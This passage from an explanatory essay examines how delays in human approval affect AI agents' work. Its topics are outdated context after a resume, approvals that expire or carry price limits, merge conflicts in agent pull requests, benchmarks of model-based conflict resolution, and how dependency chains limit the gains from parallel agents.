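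When the prompt left out the date, the four models that showed their reasoning checked the clock in 157 of 168 responses. Of the 92 answers that an agent gave after checking the clock and finding that the date had passed, 42 still treated the appointment as upcoming. Of 346 responses, including some in which the researchers supplied the time, 342 included reasoning that the appointment had passed, but 116 of those still told the user to prepare for it.

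Putting the current date in the prompt reduced the error from 71 to 28 of 118 matched cases. A note that also gave the appointment's date and stated whether it had passed, so the agent didn't have to work that out, reduced the error from 73 of 123 cases to zero. When the researchers supplied the clock reading, the error was more common after an absence of 120 days than after one of 30.

The conversations were synthetic and in Chinese, other language models scored most of the answers, and the gaps lasted weeks rather than hours. Results also varied widely between models. After checking the clock, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made the error in 20 of 24 answers and its successor, V4.1-Flash, made it in none of 21, so part of this weakness may disappear with newer models.

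Most approval delays are too short for a calendar date to matter much. A changed record is more typical, and Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested this in two office tasks that have nothing to do with code. In one, Claude Opus 5 booked clinic appointments, and the location of a session changed after the agent had seen it. The agent succeeded in:

- 0 of 16 bookings with no further information
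- 2 of 16 when the confirmation page reminded it to verify the session and linked to the record
- 15 of 16 when the page also displayed the new location

In the other task, the agent approved insurance claims, and the policy's payment limit changed after the agent had read it. Opus 5 approved the right amount in all 10 cases without help. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 1 of 10, or 9 of 10 when the approval page displayed the current policy again. Opus did much better here than at booking, possibly because the claims instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions contained nothing similar. The samples are small, and the limit changed between two of the agent's steps without a person pausing the work.

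Models also make mistakes in broader tests. The best model scored 55.2% on *STALE* (2026), a set of 400 scenarios about outdated memories. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on tasks with expiring links and login tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 did best at 77.8%, though models also lost points for failing to copy a token exactly.

Telling a resumed agent only that time has passed is therefore a weak precaution. In all three experiments that tried something like it, agents did much better when they were given the specific new fact, or training or rules about when to check. The program that resumes the agent can supply the new fact only if someone has specified which facts to look up, which is easy for an appointment date but hard for a plan that depends on 40 source files.

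### What the person has forgotten

Suppose a developer gives an agent a task at nine, works on something else, and opens the approval request at three. She has to remember what she asked for and why, and work out for the first time what the agent did.

Most available measurements are of programmers returning to their own work, before they had agents to supervise. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2018) cites a study by Parnin and Rugaber in which 86 programmers resumed only a small percentage of interrupted tasks in under a minute. According to *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026), Meyer and colleagues found in 2024 that recovering from an on-screen interruption took 10–15 minutes for bug fixes and 30–60 minutes for architecture and security work.

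Those figures may not carry over to approvals. Resuming should be quicker for an approver because she doesn't have to write the next line of code, but her lack of any detailed memory of the work should slow her down. If resuming takes roughly ten minutes, it costs \$10 for a developer whose time costs \$60 an hour, about 14 times the 72-cent charge for letting a long Claude Opus 5.5 session expire.

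A faster answer doesn't eliminate this cost. A developer who responds at once has to interrupt her other work and then get back into it, so the delay partly determines which task she has to recover. Answering several requests together can save effort if they concern the same code. Choosing when to switch doesn't necessarily make it easy. The same 2026 paper cites a study of 17 developers and 4,910 tasks, in which interruptions that people initiated themselves could be more disruptive than external ones.

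In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 developers at Microsoft who regularly supervised several agents, usually with about three sessions at a time. The developers missed moments when an agent needed input, lost track of which session was working on which feature, and struggled to recover the context after interruptions.

The researchers then built a tool with a planning page, a log of each session and a dashboard that shows which agents need attention. In an experiment with 16 developers, participants completed 63% more tickets per unit of time on short tasks when they used the tool. They reported spending less effort on tracking and switching, and found it easier to recover context, but didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. These ratings suggest that a good summary helps a person find her place more readily than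 it helps her judge the work. But they concern short tasks, and don't measure how long someone needs to get back into a task that has waited four hours.

### A purchase order approved six hours late

A proposed action can go out of date even if the agent and the person both remember everything. Computer scientists use the term "gap between check and use" for the time between checking that an action is right and carrying it out. Human approval can lengthen this gap from milliseconds to hours.

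Suppose a clinic needs 200 air filters. At 9:00, an agent finds a supplier with 260 in stock at \$45 each. The clinic has \$10,000 left in its supplies budget, so the agent requests approval for a \$9,000 order. The manager is busy and doesn't approve it until 15:00. A program then immediately orders 200 filters at whatever the supplier now charges.

| What happened by 15:00 | Result of sending the order | Outcome |
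|---|---|---|
| Stock fell to 230 | The clinic gets 200 filters for \$9,000 | Harmless |
| Stock fell to 120 | The supplier rejects the order | Failed |
| The price rose to \$52 | The clinic pays \$10,400, which is \$400 over budget | Goes through, but the manager would no longer want it |
| A colleague bought 200 filters elsewhere | The clinic pays \$9,000 for filters it doesn't need | Goes through, but the manager would no longer want it |

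The rejected order delays the clinic by six hours, but everyone can see that something went wrong. If the price has risen or a colleague has already bought the filters, the approval is still valid and the order is confirmed, so the clinic may not notice the problem until someone reads the accounts or opens the storeroom.

If the order states a price of \$45 and the price rises to \$52, the order will fail instead of going over budget. But the supplier can't detect the colleague's purchase, however the order is worded, because that information exists only inside the clinic.

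Running more agents in parallel doesn't shorten this gap, and it can add to the risk. If the clinic has several purchasing agents, one could buy the filters while another is still waiting for approval to order them.

### Approvals that expire

One remedy is to let approvals expire, as in the system that *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) describes. Each approval there also works only once, so a program that retries a payment can't pay twice. The approval also depends on the state of the task. If someone approves an invoice and the company then blocks the vendor, the old approval no longer authorizes the payment.

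A system also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In *Right to History* (2026), an operator can set a timeout, after which the system treats the request as rejected. Jules instead approves a plan automatically when its timer runs out. When a person approves an action, the system in *Right to History* repeats its permission checks before running it, because permissions may have changed during the wait.

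The effect of an expiry time depends on when it starts. Suppose the clinic's approvals last one hour. If the hour starts when the manager approves the order, the order still goes out at 15:00 with a price that is six hours old, so the limit doesn't prevent the use of an outdated price. If the hour starts when the agent reads the price, the approval expires before the manager opens the request. An expiry time that starts with the quote must be longer than the usual approval delay to work.

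Even then, a time limit is a poor substitute for knowing whether anything changed. The price may rise after five minutes or stay the same for a month, so any limit will reject some orders that are still fine and accept some that aren't.

### Running the action only if nothing changed

A program can check for changes directly. Databases have done this for decades with a method called optimistic concurrency control, in which each record has a version number that increases with every change. The agent's program notes that the supplier's record is at version 11, and the order goes through only if that number is the same when the order is placed. The method is called optimistic because nobody locks the record in the meantime. Locking would be safer for the clinic, but it would prevent the supplier from selling those filters to anyone else for six hours. *CoAgent* (2026) argues that neither method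 suits agents well.

A version check can block an operation even when the change it detects is harmless. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, using 16 operations that an infrastructure agent might perform, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. They changed the data just before each operation took effect. In the main test, the version check prevented every unsafe operation but also blocked 80% of the operations for which the change was harmless. A stricter check, which blocked an operation if anything anywhere had changed, blocked all of those harmless cases. These percentages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, and don't show how often real agents would face each kind.

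This problem gets worse with longer waits. Suppose the supplier's stock record changes twice an hour on average. By the formula above, the chance that its version is unchanged is 72% after ten minutes and $e^{-12}$, or about 6 in a million, after six hours. A version check after six hours would reject almost every order the manager approved, including the many for which the record had changed only because someone else had bought 30 filters.

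The program should also record the version number itself instead of relying on the model to supply it. Some of the small models that Zheng, Long and colleagues tested often gave the wrong number. If a change then raised the record's version to that number, the check passed. This let through unsafe operations in 4.9% of all decisions across three models, compared with none when the program kept the number.

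### Writing limits into the approval

The manager cares about the price, the budget and whether the clinic still needs filters, not whether the supplier's record is at version 11. So she could approve 200 filters at up to \$48 each, provided that the budget covers them and nobody has filled the request already. The program could then order without asking her again if stock dropped to 230 or the price was \$47, but it wouldn't order at \$52.

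Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, built a system that works this way. Their main example is an agent that has proposed a refund of £80 and is waiting for approval. The company lets it refund up to £100. During the wait, one of several things may happen:

- The customer's display name changes. The system updates the name and keeps the refund.
- The limit falls to £90. The refund is still within it, so nothing happens.
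- Someone corrects the record to show that the product had no defect. The agent has to plan again.
- The limit falls to £50, or another worker issues the refund first. The system blocks the action.

A version check would treat all of these alike. In Lyu and colleagues' tests, which also covered cloud repairs and purchasing, it made the agent plan again after every harmless change. Their system kept every action that was still valid and stopped every one that wasn't. But the 210,000 runs were repetitions of only 15 cases, no language model took part, and the developers who wrote the conditions also defined the right answers. The result shows that the method works if someone supplies the correct conditions, but the tests didn't measure how often people or agents would write them.

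Missing conditions are the main danger. When Lyu and colleagues randomly deleted the link to a critical fact in 5% of unsafe cases, the system let through about 5% of the unsafe cases. Zheng, Long and colleagues found that a check on specific conditions blocked no harmless changes but missed all five extra hazards that its conditions didn't cover. If the manager sets a price limit but forgets to mention other purchases, the clinic can still end up with 400 filters.

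The check also has to happen together with the action. If the program looks up the price, finds it acceptable and sends the order two seconds later, the price can change in between. When Zheng, Long and colleagues forced changes into this gap, 45.5% of operations were unsafe, with or without a separate check beforehand. A database can avoid the problem by checking the conditions and making the change in a single step.

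That is harder when the facts belong to different organizations. The supplier can enforce a maximum price when it accepts the order, but it can't see the clinic's budget. The clinic could first set aside \$9,600, enough for 200 filters at \$48, and then send the order with the price limit. Lyu and colleagues show the risk of leaving out one side, using a scripted sequence in which the company's refund policy changed after the check but before the payment. A final check that covered only the customer's order let the refund through all 100 times, while one that also covered the policy stopped it all 100 times.

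### When a refresh needs a second approval

The agent could instead reread everything just before it acts. At 15:00 it finds that the price is now \$52, so 200 filters no longer fit the budget. It cuts the order to 190 filters, for \$9,880. That may be sensible, but the manager approved 200 filters for \$9,000. Unless her approval allowed for such changes, the agent has to ask again.

In *Guarded Commits*, Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose that an approval should apply only to the exact item the person approved, under the rules in force at the time. Any later edit voids the approval, and the system may send the item back for a new human review. An earlier decision can count again only if the relevant details match exactly. The researchers tested the record-keeping on existing logs of code review, translation and writing assistance, so they don't report how many extra reviews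 the rule would cause in a working company.

The second request can take as long as the first, and the facts can change again in the meantime. Suppose that important changes arrive at random at a rate of $r$ per hour, that each one makes a new approval necessary, and that the person always takes $d$ hours to answer. An approval is still good when it arrives with probability $e^{-rd}$. On average, the agent therefore needs $e^{rd}$ requests and waits

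$$d \times e^{rd} \text{ hours}$$

With one important change every 12 hours on average:

| Delay per request | Chance the approval is still good | Average number of requests | Average total wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 1.1 | 1.1 hours |
| 4 hours | 72% | 1.4 | 5.6 hours |
| 6 hours | 61% | 1.6 | 9.9 hours |
| 16 hours | 26% | 3.8 | 61 hours |

The total wait grows faster than the delay, so a delay 16 times as long leads to a total wait about 56 times as long. This calculation is pessimistic, since most people would answer a second request about the same order more quickly, and few prices keep changing in ways that matter.

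When proposals go out of date and need approval again, it takes more parallel agents to make up for the waiting. With a 4-hour delay and one hour of work per task, five agents could match one that never waits. If each task now waits 5.6 hours in total, it takes seven, even if revising the proposal takes no time. The person also has to make about 140 decisions for every 100 completed tasks, however many agents are running.

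Setting limits in the approval reduces how often the agent has to ask again. If the manager's price limit covers three quarters of the important changes, changes that need a new approval arrive every 48 hours on average instead of every 12. With a 16-hour delay, the average total wait then falls from 61 hours to 22. A higher limit would reduce it further, but the manager might pay more for the filters.

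Refreshing the request when the manager opens it, rather than after she approves it, is often better still. If the page looks up the price at 15:00, she sees \$52 and can decide about 190 filters right away. The price is then about a minute old when she decides, instead of six hours old. This works well for a price because looking it up takes a second. If the agent has to run a 40-minute test suite before it can update its proposal, she will probably have gone back to her other work by the time it finishes.

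A temporary reservation can keep the second attempt from going out of date. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a system for agents that edit the same files. When the system rejects an outdated edit, it returns the current file with a list of what changed, and briefly reserves the file for that agent so that another agent can't make the next attempt outdated too. The clinic could ask the supplier to hold 190 filters at \$52 while the manager reconsiders. A supplier might agree to that for an hour, but if the manager usually takes six, it will want to charge for the hold or sell the filters to somebody else.

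## How does waiting make a change harder to merge?

A pull request depends on all the code around it, whereas a purchase order depends on a few facts, such as a price and a budget. Other people and agents keep changing the surrounding code while the pull request waits for approval.

An agent normally works on a branch, which starts as a copy of the main code. The branch doesn't include changes that people merge into the main code after the agent starts, so the two differ more and more, which programmers call drift.

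### How Git finds a conflict

Suppose an online shop keeps its settings in a single file. At 9:00, an agent creates a branch, shortens the delivery time from 5 days to 3, raises the maximum number of items per order from 20 to 25, and asks for approval. While the agent waits, a colleague merges a change that lowers the free shipping threshold from €100 to €50 and raises the maximum number of items to 30.

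| Setting | At 9:00 | Main code now | Agent's branch | After the merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free shipping from | €100 | €50 | €100 | €50 |
| Delivery time | 5 days | 5 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| Maximum items | 20 | 30 | 25 | Conflict |

Git, the version control program behind GitHub, combines the two versions with a three-way merge, which compares each version with their common ancestor, here the file at 9:00. If a line changed in only one version, Git uses the changed line. If it changed differently in both, Git marks the conflict for someone else to resolve. Without the common ancestor, Git couldn't determine whether the €50 in one version or the €100 in the other was new.

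The settings in this example have to be a few lines apart, because Git also reports a conflict when the two sides edit adjacent lines. It does the same if one side edits a file that the other has deleted, or if both create a file with the same name but different contents.

The agent's branch didn't change during the wait. If it had been merged first, the colleague would have had to resolve the conflict instead. The two changes conflict over the maximum in either order, but the delay determines who has to resolve the conflict, and a longer delay lets more changes get merged first.

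### A daily chance of conflict

Suppose that each day there is a probability $q$ that somebody merges a change that conflicts with the waiting one. After $t$ days, the chance of a conflict is

$$1-(1-q)^t$$

At an illustrative 3% a day, this is 3% after one day, 19% after seven and 26% after ten.

Waiting leads to conflicts only because other changes merge in the meantime. If ten changes a day reach the main code, roughly the output of the three OpenAI engineers Lopopolo describes, a 3% daily chance of conflict means that each merged change has about a 0.3% chance of conflicting with the waiting one. If the team adds agents and merges 50 changes a day, the daily chance rises to 14%.

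| Wait | Chance of conflict at 10 merges a day | Chance of conflict at 50 merges a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.5% | 2.5% |
| 1 day | 3% | 14% |
| 7 days | 19% | 66% |
| 10 days | 26% | 78% |

A team that adds parallel agents to make up for approval delay also makes each day of delay more likely to cause a conflict, which weakens the claim that parallel agents make the delay irrelevant. The extra agents avoid adding this risk only if they work on different code, as Willison's six agents did in six separate repositories.

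Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, measured how long agents' pull requests take to reach a decision, using 33,596 of them from popular repositories on GitHub. Half of those from OpenAI's Codex that reached a decision did so in under an hour. The median was 9 hours for Devin, a coding agent from the company Cognition, and 13 hours for GitHub's Copilot. At 3% a day, a 13-hour wait carries a 1.6% risk of conflict, which few teams would worry about. But the averages for Devin and Copilot were above 80 hours, because some requests took far longer than the median, and 80 hours carries a risk of about 10%. (These times run from opening to merging or closing, so they include any revisions by the agent.)

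The model also treats all changes alike. A change that adds a new file may have almost no risk of conflict, while one that edits a frequently edited configuration file may have a high risk. Suppose half of all changes have no risk and the other half have a 6% risk each day. The average risk on the first day is still 3%, but after 30 days 42% of the changes are in conflict, compared with 60% if every change had a 3% daily risk.

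### How often agents' pull requests conflict

Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *AGENTICFLICT*, tested real pull requests from five coding agents by reconstructing the two versions of the code and running the merge. Of the 107,026 they managed to test, 27.67% had a conflict. The median conflicting request had conflicts in two files, but a minority had much larger conflicts, which raised the average to 4.4 files and 540 lines.

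The conflict rate ranged from about 15% for Copilot to about 32% for Codex. It also rose with the size of the request, from 9.9% among the smallest (a median of 2 changed lines) to nearly 30% at a median of 25 lines. It leveled off at 32–33% between 46 and 185 lines and was slightly lower for the largest requests.

Ogenrwot and Businge excluded merged pull requests because Git doesn't record conflicts that developers resolved before merging. The 27.67% conflict rate therefore covers only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging, which made up about 15% of the 932,791 in the original collection. If none of the others had ever had a conflict, the rate for all agent pull requests would be about 4%. The true rate is probably higher, but the data can't show by how much.

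Ogenrwot and Businge don't analyze the age of the requests either. They tested closed requests against the main code as it was when the requests closed, and open ones against the main code as it was when they collected the data, so an abandoned request could have been tested against code that was months newer. Sometimes a conflict leads a person to give up, as with a pull request to OpenAI's Codex repository whose contributor couldn't resolve the conflict. In other cases, people may have lost interest before the conflict appeared. Ogenrwot and Businge cite a study by Watanabe and colleagues in which conflicts accounted for just over 1% of rejected agent pull requests, so conflicts probably result from neglect more often than they cause it.

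Agents whose requests waited longer for a decision did not consistently have higher conflict rates. Codex had the fastest decisions in Nachuma and Zibran's data but the highest conflict rate here, while Copilot had the slowest median and the lowest conflict rate. The comparison is loose because most of the requests Nachuma and Zibran timed had been merged.

### When agents conflict with one another

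A waiting change can also conflict with other waiting changes once they are merged. Using data from December 2024 to July 2025, Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026) found in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* that 79.4% of agents' pull requests were open at the same time as another agent's request in the same repository. In 99.5% of these overlapping pairs, both requests came from the same product, such as two Codex tasks.

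The researchers then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two changes. They could test 716 pairs. The changes conflicted in 19.8% of pairs from the same product and 41.7% of pairs from different products. The second figure comes from only 115 pairs, and repositories where people use several products may be busier, so the difference doesn't show that mixing products causes conflicts.

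About 42% of the conflicts that Git reported involved whole files. Either one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, or both had created the same file with different contents. One would expect the second kind if two agents had received nearly the same task.

The 19.8% may partly measure ordinary drift. If agent A branched off on Monday and agent B on Thursday, B's branch includes everything people merged in between. A test merge of A with B therefore also finds conflicts between A and those changes.

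Even so, 19.8% is a high rate for a team running many agents. If five other changes reach the main code first and each has an independent 19.8% chance of conflicting with the waiting one, the chance of at least one conflict is

$$1-(1-0.198)^5 = 67\%$$

In the earlier example with 17 agents and a 16-hour delay, 16 other changes would be approved between the start of a task and the approval of its own change, and the same formula gives 97%.

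However, conflicts are probably not independent. The 19.8% is an average over many repositories, some of which probably have far more conflicts than others. In the most extreme case, agents' changes always conflict in a fifth of repositories and never conflict in the rest. The chance of a conflict would then stay at about 20% however many other changes there were. If half the repositories had a 39.6% rate per pair and the rest had none, the chance of a conflict with at least one of five other changes would be 46%. Conflicts can also be uneven within a repository, because a change to a file that everyone edits may conflict with all five others, while a change to an obscure file conflicts with none.

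A team can make conflicts less likely by giving parallel agents tasks in different parts of the code. Before coding agents were common, Dias, Borba and Barreto (2020), in *Understanding predictive factors for merge conflicts*, studied 73,504 merges in web applications written in Ruby and Python. These applications keep the files for one feature, such as blog posts, in a recognizable group. When both sides of a merge had changed the same group, the odds of a conflict were 6.1 times as high in the Ruby projects and 4.4 times as high in the Python projects. Separate tasks can still conflict. In the Ruby projects, 43% of conflicting merges involved separate groups, often because both sides had edited a shared configuration file.

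### Does age matter, or only size?

Older branches tend to be bigger, so a high conflict rate among them could come from the size of the change rather than the wait. Studies of human developers that predate the current agents have tried to separate the two.

*Predicting Merge Conflicts in Collaborative Software Development* (Owhadi-Kareshk, Nadi and Rubin, 2019) analyzed 267,657 merges, of which 8% had a conflict. The best predictor of a conflict was the number of files that both sides had changed, with a correlation of 0.52 to 0.60 depending on the programming language. The number of commits, or saved sets of changes, since the two sides split had a weaker correlation of 0.28 to 0.35. The length of time a branch had been in development had practically no correlation with conflict.

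Dias and colleagues found that development time had a small effect. In the Ruby projects, a one-standard-deviation increase in development time raised the odds of a conflict by 4–9%. The same relative increase in the number of commits made the odds 3.5 times as high.

Development time includes the time spent writing the code, so the measure closest to approval delay in *Understanding Predictive Factors for Merge Conflicts* is the gap between the last commits on the two sides. If an agent finishes on Monday and the last change to the main code before the merge comes on Thursday, the gap is three days. The gap had no detectable effect on conflicts in the Ruby projects. In the Python projects, longer gaps went with slightly lower odds of a conflict, according to the study's online appendix, which has the same title.

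These results don't show that waiting is harmless, because Dias and colleagues compared merges with similar numbers of commits or changed files, counting both sides. Waiting makes merging harder by letting commits accumulate on the main code, so holding their number constant hides most of the effect. But even the unadjusted comparison in the appendix shows only a weak link between the gap and the number of conflicts, with a correlation of 0.08 for Ruby and 0.06 for Python.

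The correlation may be so weak for several reasons. Branches may wait longest in quiet projects, where little else changes. Careful developers regularly merge the main branch into their own, which gives the two a newer common ancestor. Both studies looked only at completed merges, so they missed branches abandoned because of a conflict.

When two versions of a codebase stay permanently separate and both keep changing, merges can keep producing conflicts even if they are frequent. For its Edge browser, Microsoft maintains its own modified copy of a codebase that others keep changing, and regularly merges their changes into it. *Can Program Synthesis be Used to Learn Merge Conflict Resolutions?* (2021) reports that an average of 80.4% of those merges had conflicts in spring 2020, with about 258 conflicting files a week. The conflicts continued because Microsoft's modifications were still there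 at each merge.

How long a request has waited is therefore a poor guide to its risk of conflict. A reviewer who wants to prevent conflicts should start with requests that touch files other people are changing, even if older requests are waiting.

### Changes that merge cleanly and fail together

Suppose an agent opens a pull request that adds a refund page to the shop's code. The page is in a new file and calls an existing function, `send_receipt`. While the pull request waits, a colleague renames the function to `email_receipt` and updates every place in the main code that uses it. Git combines the two changes without a conflict because they are in different files, but the refund page now calls a function that doesn't exist.

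This is a semantic conflict. Each change worked on its own, and a careful reviewer of either one would have had no reason to reject it.

How soon anyone notices the error depends on the language and the tests. In Java, the program would fail to compile. Xu and colleagues call this a build conflict and reserve "semantic conflict" for code that builds but runs incorrectly. In Python, the error may not appear until a customer asks for a refund, unless a test covers the refund page.

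Some semantic conflicts never cause an error message. Suppose the colleague changes the function `refund_amount` to return cents instead of euros, and updates all the existing code to match. The agent's refund page still treats the result as euros, so once merged, it pays each customer a hundred times too much.

AgenticFlict and the study by Xu and colleagues count only the conflicts that Git detects, so neither shows how often agents' edits merge cleanly but still conflict. These studies also cover only software, although the same problem can occur elsewhere. If one agent renames "the Supplier" to "the Vendor" throughout a contract while another adds a clause about the Supplier, the two edits can merge cleanly and leave a clause about an undefined party, and a contract has no test suite to catch the error.

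### Testing the same change again and again

The agent ran its tests before the colleague renamed the function, so the results don't apply to the combined code. A cautious team could retest every waiting change whenever the main code changes. In the example with a 4-hour delay, somebody merges a change every hour, so the team would test each change about four extra times. With a 16-hour delay, it would test each change about 16 extra times, which adds nearly 11 hours of machine time per change if the test suite takes 40 minutes.

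Testing the combined code once, after approval, takes much less computing time. But another change may reach the main code during the 40-minute test, making the result out of date again. On a busy project, this can keep happening.

A merge queue solves that problem. Approved changes join a line, and the queue tests each one together with the current main code and everything ahead of it. If A, B and C are waiting, it tests A, then A with B, then all three. A change reaches the main code only if its combination passes.

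Testing one combination at a time would limit the team to 36 merges a day with a 40-minute test suite. Many queues therefore test several combinations at once, assuming the earlier changes will pass. If changes A, B and C are queued in that order and A fails, the queue removes A and has to test B and C again without it. When 5% of changes fail, the nine changes ahead of the tenth all pass only 63% of the time, so the queue has to repeat the tenth change's test in more than a third of cases.

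A merge queue makes it much safer to run many agents at once, but it only helps after approval. A pull request that waits four days for a reviewer joins the queue after four days of other changes have been merged. If Git then finds a conflict, such as whether the shop's maximum should be 25 or 30 items, the queue can't resolve it and sends the change back. The queue will also merge the hundredfold refund unless a test checks the amount.

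### Can agents resolve the conflicts themselves?

*LLM-based vs. Search-based Merge Conflict Resolution* (2026) reports that large studies have found developers can resolve the vast majority of merge conflicts without writing new code. They mostly choose or combine lines that already exist in one version or the other, which seems like a suitable job for a language model.

Schesch and Ernst (2026), in *Merge-Bench*, gave models 7,938 conflicts from 1,439 repositories in 11 programming languages, and compared the answers with what the developers had done. They ignored differences in comments and spacing. The models date from 2025:

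| | Same code as the developer | Different code | Left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.6% | 42.1% | 5.3% |
| o3 Pro | 45.1% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 44.8% | 34.5% | 20.4% |

The models were instructed to leave a conflict unresolved if they weren't sure of the intent behind both sides' changes. Schesch and Ernst argue that this is often the right choice, because a wrong resolution is worse for a programmer than an open conflict. Git flags open conflicts, so they are easier to notice than wrong resolutions, which look finished.

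If a wrong resolution does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on 100 conflicts is $52.6 - 2 \times 42.1 = -31.6$, and the programmer would be better off without it. The model breaks even when a wrong resolution does 1.25 times as much harm as a right one does good. This estimate is too pessimistic to the extent that "different code" includes valid solutions that the developer didn't choose.

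Shen (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?*, tested newer models. The models had to resolve every conflict, with up to four more attempts if the result wasn't valid Java. Another model judged whether each answer had the same meaning as the developer's, even if the wording differed. Among conflicts that required a real choice between the two sides, GPT-5.4 matched the developer in 27 of 49 cases (55%), and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 29 of the 47 cases where it gave a gradable answer (62%).

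Older merge tools follow fixed rules about the structure of the code and often do nothing when those rules don't apply. The best of five such tools matched the developer in 37% of the 49 cases. Another was about as accurate as GPT-5.4 on the conflicts it attempted, so the models' main advantage was that they always produced an answer. That advantage is smaller if wrong answers are as harmful as Schesch and Ernst suggest.

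Shen presents the models' scores as lower bounds. When he checked the judge against 292 human verdicts on the output of the older tools, it never accepted a bad resolution but recognized only 65% of the good ones. If it recognized the same share of GPT-5.4's good resolutions, the real success rate would be about 85%. However, the judge accepted four of the five model answers that failed a basic check of the code's structure, so the scores may include a few broken answers.

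Both studies gave the models only the conflict or, at most, the whole file containing it. A coding agent can normally also search the repository, read the colleague's pull request, run the tests, and check its own conversation for why it made its change. It should therefore do better, and more capable models have been released since the studies. But Schesch and Ernst excluded any conflict with more than 20 lines on one side, and real conflicts in agents' pull requests can be much larger.

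The computing cost of an attempt is usually small, even if the agent's session has expired from the cache. Checking whether the agent got it right costs more.

### Does a resolved change need a new approval?

Suppose a manager approved the agent's increase from 20 to 25 items, and Git then reports a conflict with the colleague's change to 30. Keeping 25 would undo a decision that somebody else has already approved, while choosing 30 would drop part of what the manager approved. A person therefore needs to decide, and the colleague may be better to ask than the manager.

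Other conflicts take less judgment to resolve. If the agent and the colleague have each added a different country to the end of the same list, Git reports a conflict, but the obvious fix is to keep both. A second full review would add little, so a team could let the agent resolve such conflicts by itself, provided that the result contains every line from both sides and the tests pass.

Under Bindschaedler and colleagues' strict rule, even the list of countries would need another review. GitHub offers an optional setting that voids an approval when the proposed changes no longer match what the reviewer saw. A strict rule is safer, but it can make a change wait for another slow review. Suppose a review takes seven days, nobody checks for conflicts until it ends, and each conflict requires a new review. With ten merges a day, the average change needs 1.2 reviews and waits about 9 days in total.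 With 50 merges a day, it needs 2.9 reviews and waits about 20 days.

The agent can avoid most of these extra reviews by resolving conflicts before the reviewer starts. It could merge the latest main code into its branch early each morning, run the tests and add a note about any choice it made. If it does this at 8:30 and the reviewer approves the change at 9:00, new conflicts can come only from changes others merge in that half hour or while the change is in the merge queue. The reviewer also sees the agent's choice between 25 and 30 items during the review instead of in a second request later.

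Updating the branch during a review is riskier, because the code may change while the reviewer is reading it. One common method, rebasing, rewrites the branch as if the agent had started from the latest main code. The agent then has to overwrite the earlier version on GitHub with a force push, which can make it hard for a reviewer to see what has changed since the last reading. Nachuma and Zibran found that pull requests with a force push during review were less likely to be merged, after allowing for their size and which agent wrote them. The force pushes may not be the cause, since requests already in trouble probably need more of them. But an agent can avoid the force push by merging the main code into its branch, which keeps the earlier commits and puts any conflict resolution in a separate commit that the reviewer can check.

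## What happens to the work that depends on the decision?

In the example with five agents and a four-hour wait, agent B could start without anything from agent A, but in many projects one step depends on another. GitHub's *Turn one giant AI-generated pull request to a reviewable stack* describes adding product search to an online shop in four steps: a catalog of products, a search service that reads the catalog, a chat assistant that calls the service, and cards that show the products it finds. With a buy button on each card as a fifth step, every step after the first would need the one before it.

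Suppose each step takes $a$ hours of work and $W$ hours of approval, and the agent doesn't start a step until someone has approved the previous one. A chain of $k$ steps then takes

$$k(a+W) \text{ hours}$$

A project with five one-hour steps, each followed by a four-hour approval, takes 25 hours, 20 of them spent waiting. Adding agents doesn't help, because no step is open to work on during those 20 hours. If each approval takes 16 hours, the same five hours of work take 85 hours.

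### More output, but no earlier finish

Suppose the team has five projects like this one and gives one to each of five agents, which start an hour apart. The table compares them with a single agent that does the projects one after another and never waits for approval.

| | Five agents, 4-hour approvals | One agent, instant approvals |
|---|---|---|
| First project finished | Hour 25 | Hour 5 |
| Second | Hour 26 | Hour 10 |
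| Third | Hour 27 | Hour 15 |
| Fourth | Hour 28 | Hour 20 |
| Fifth | Hour 29 | Hour 25 |

Both complete 25 steps, but with the five agents the first project arrives 20 hours later, and the average project finishes at hour 27 instead of hour 15. A manager who looks at throughput will see little harm, because the five agents finish all the steps only four hours later.

A project can't finish before its critical path, the chain of dependent steps that takes the longest. Approval delays matter most on this path, because other steps often have time to spare. If the product search also needs a help page that takes an hour to write and depends on nothing else, approving that page can take up to 24 hours without delaying the project.

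*The Auton Agentic AI Framework* (Cao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that works out which of an agent's steps depend on one another and runs the rest in parallel. The total time then depends on the critical path, the longest chain of dependent steps, rather than on the sum of all the steps. A slow approval on that path still delays everything after it.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, shows how little extra agents can help. If a share $s$ of the work has to happen in sequence, $N$ agents can speed up the project by a factor of at most

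$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/N}$$

A project might have ten steps of five hours each, including approval. Five steps form a chain, in which each depends on the one before, and the other five are independent. A single agent that waits for each approval before starting the next step needs 50 hours. Even an unlimited number of agents can only halve that time, because the chain alone takes 25 hours.

The formula assumes that no other work happens during the sequential part. Here a second agent can do the five independent steps while the first works through the chain, so two agents reach the 25-hour limit and a third would not reduce the time further. If approvals took one hour instead of four, the same two agents would finish in 10 hours.

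In *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, Geng describes an experiment in which a manager agent mapped the dependencies in a large programming task, gave independent parts to other agents and merged their work. Adding agents helped, but the returns diminished once there were more agents than parts that could run in parallel. The manager agent did the merging, so this limit came from the work itself. Human approval would add time to each step that later work depends on.

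*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which a request for approval returns immediately with an estimated waiting time, and the agent can do other tasks until the decision arrives. However, the steps after the one awaiting approval still can't start.

### Building on work that nobody has approved

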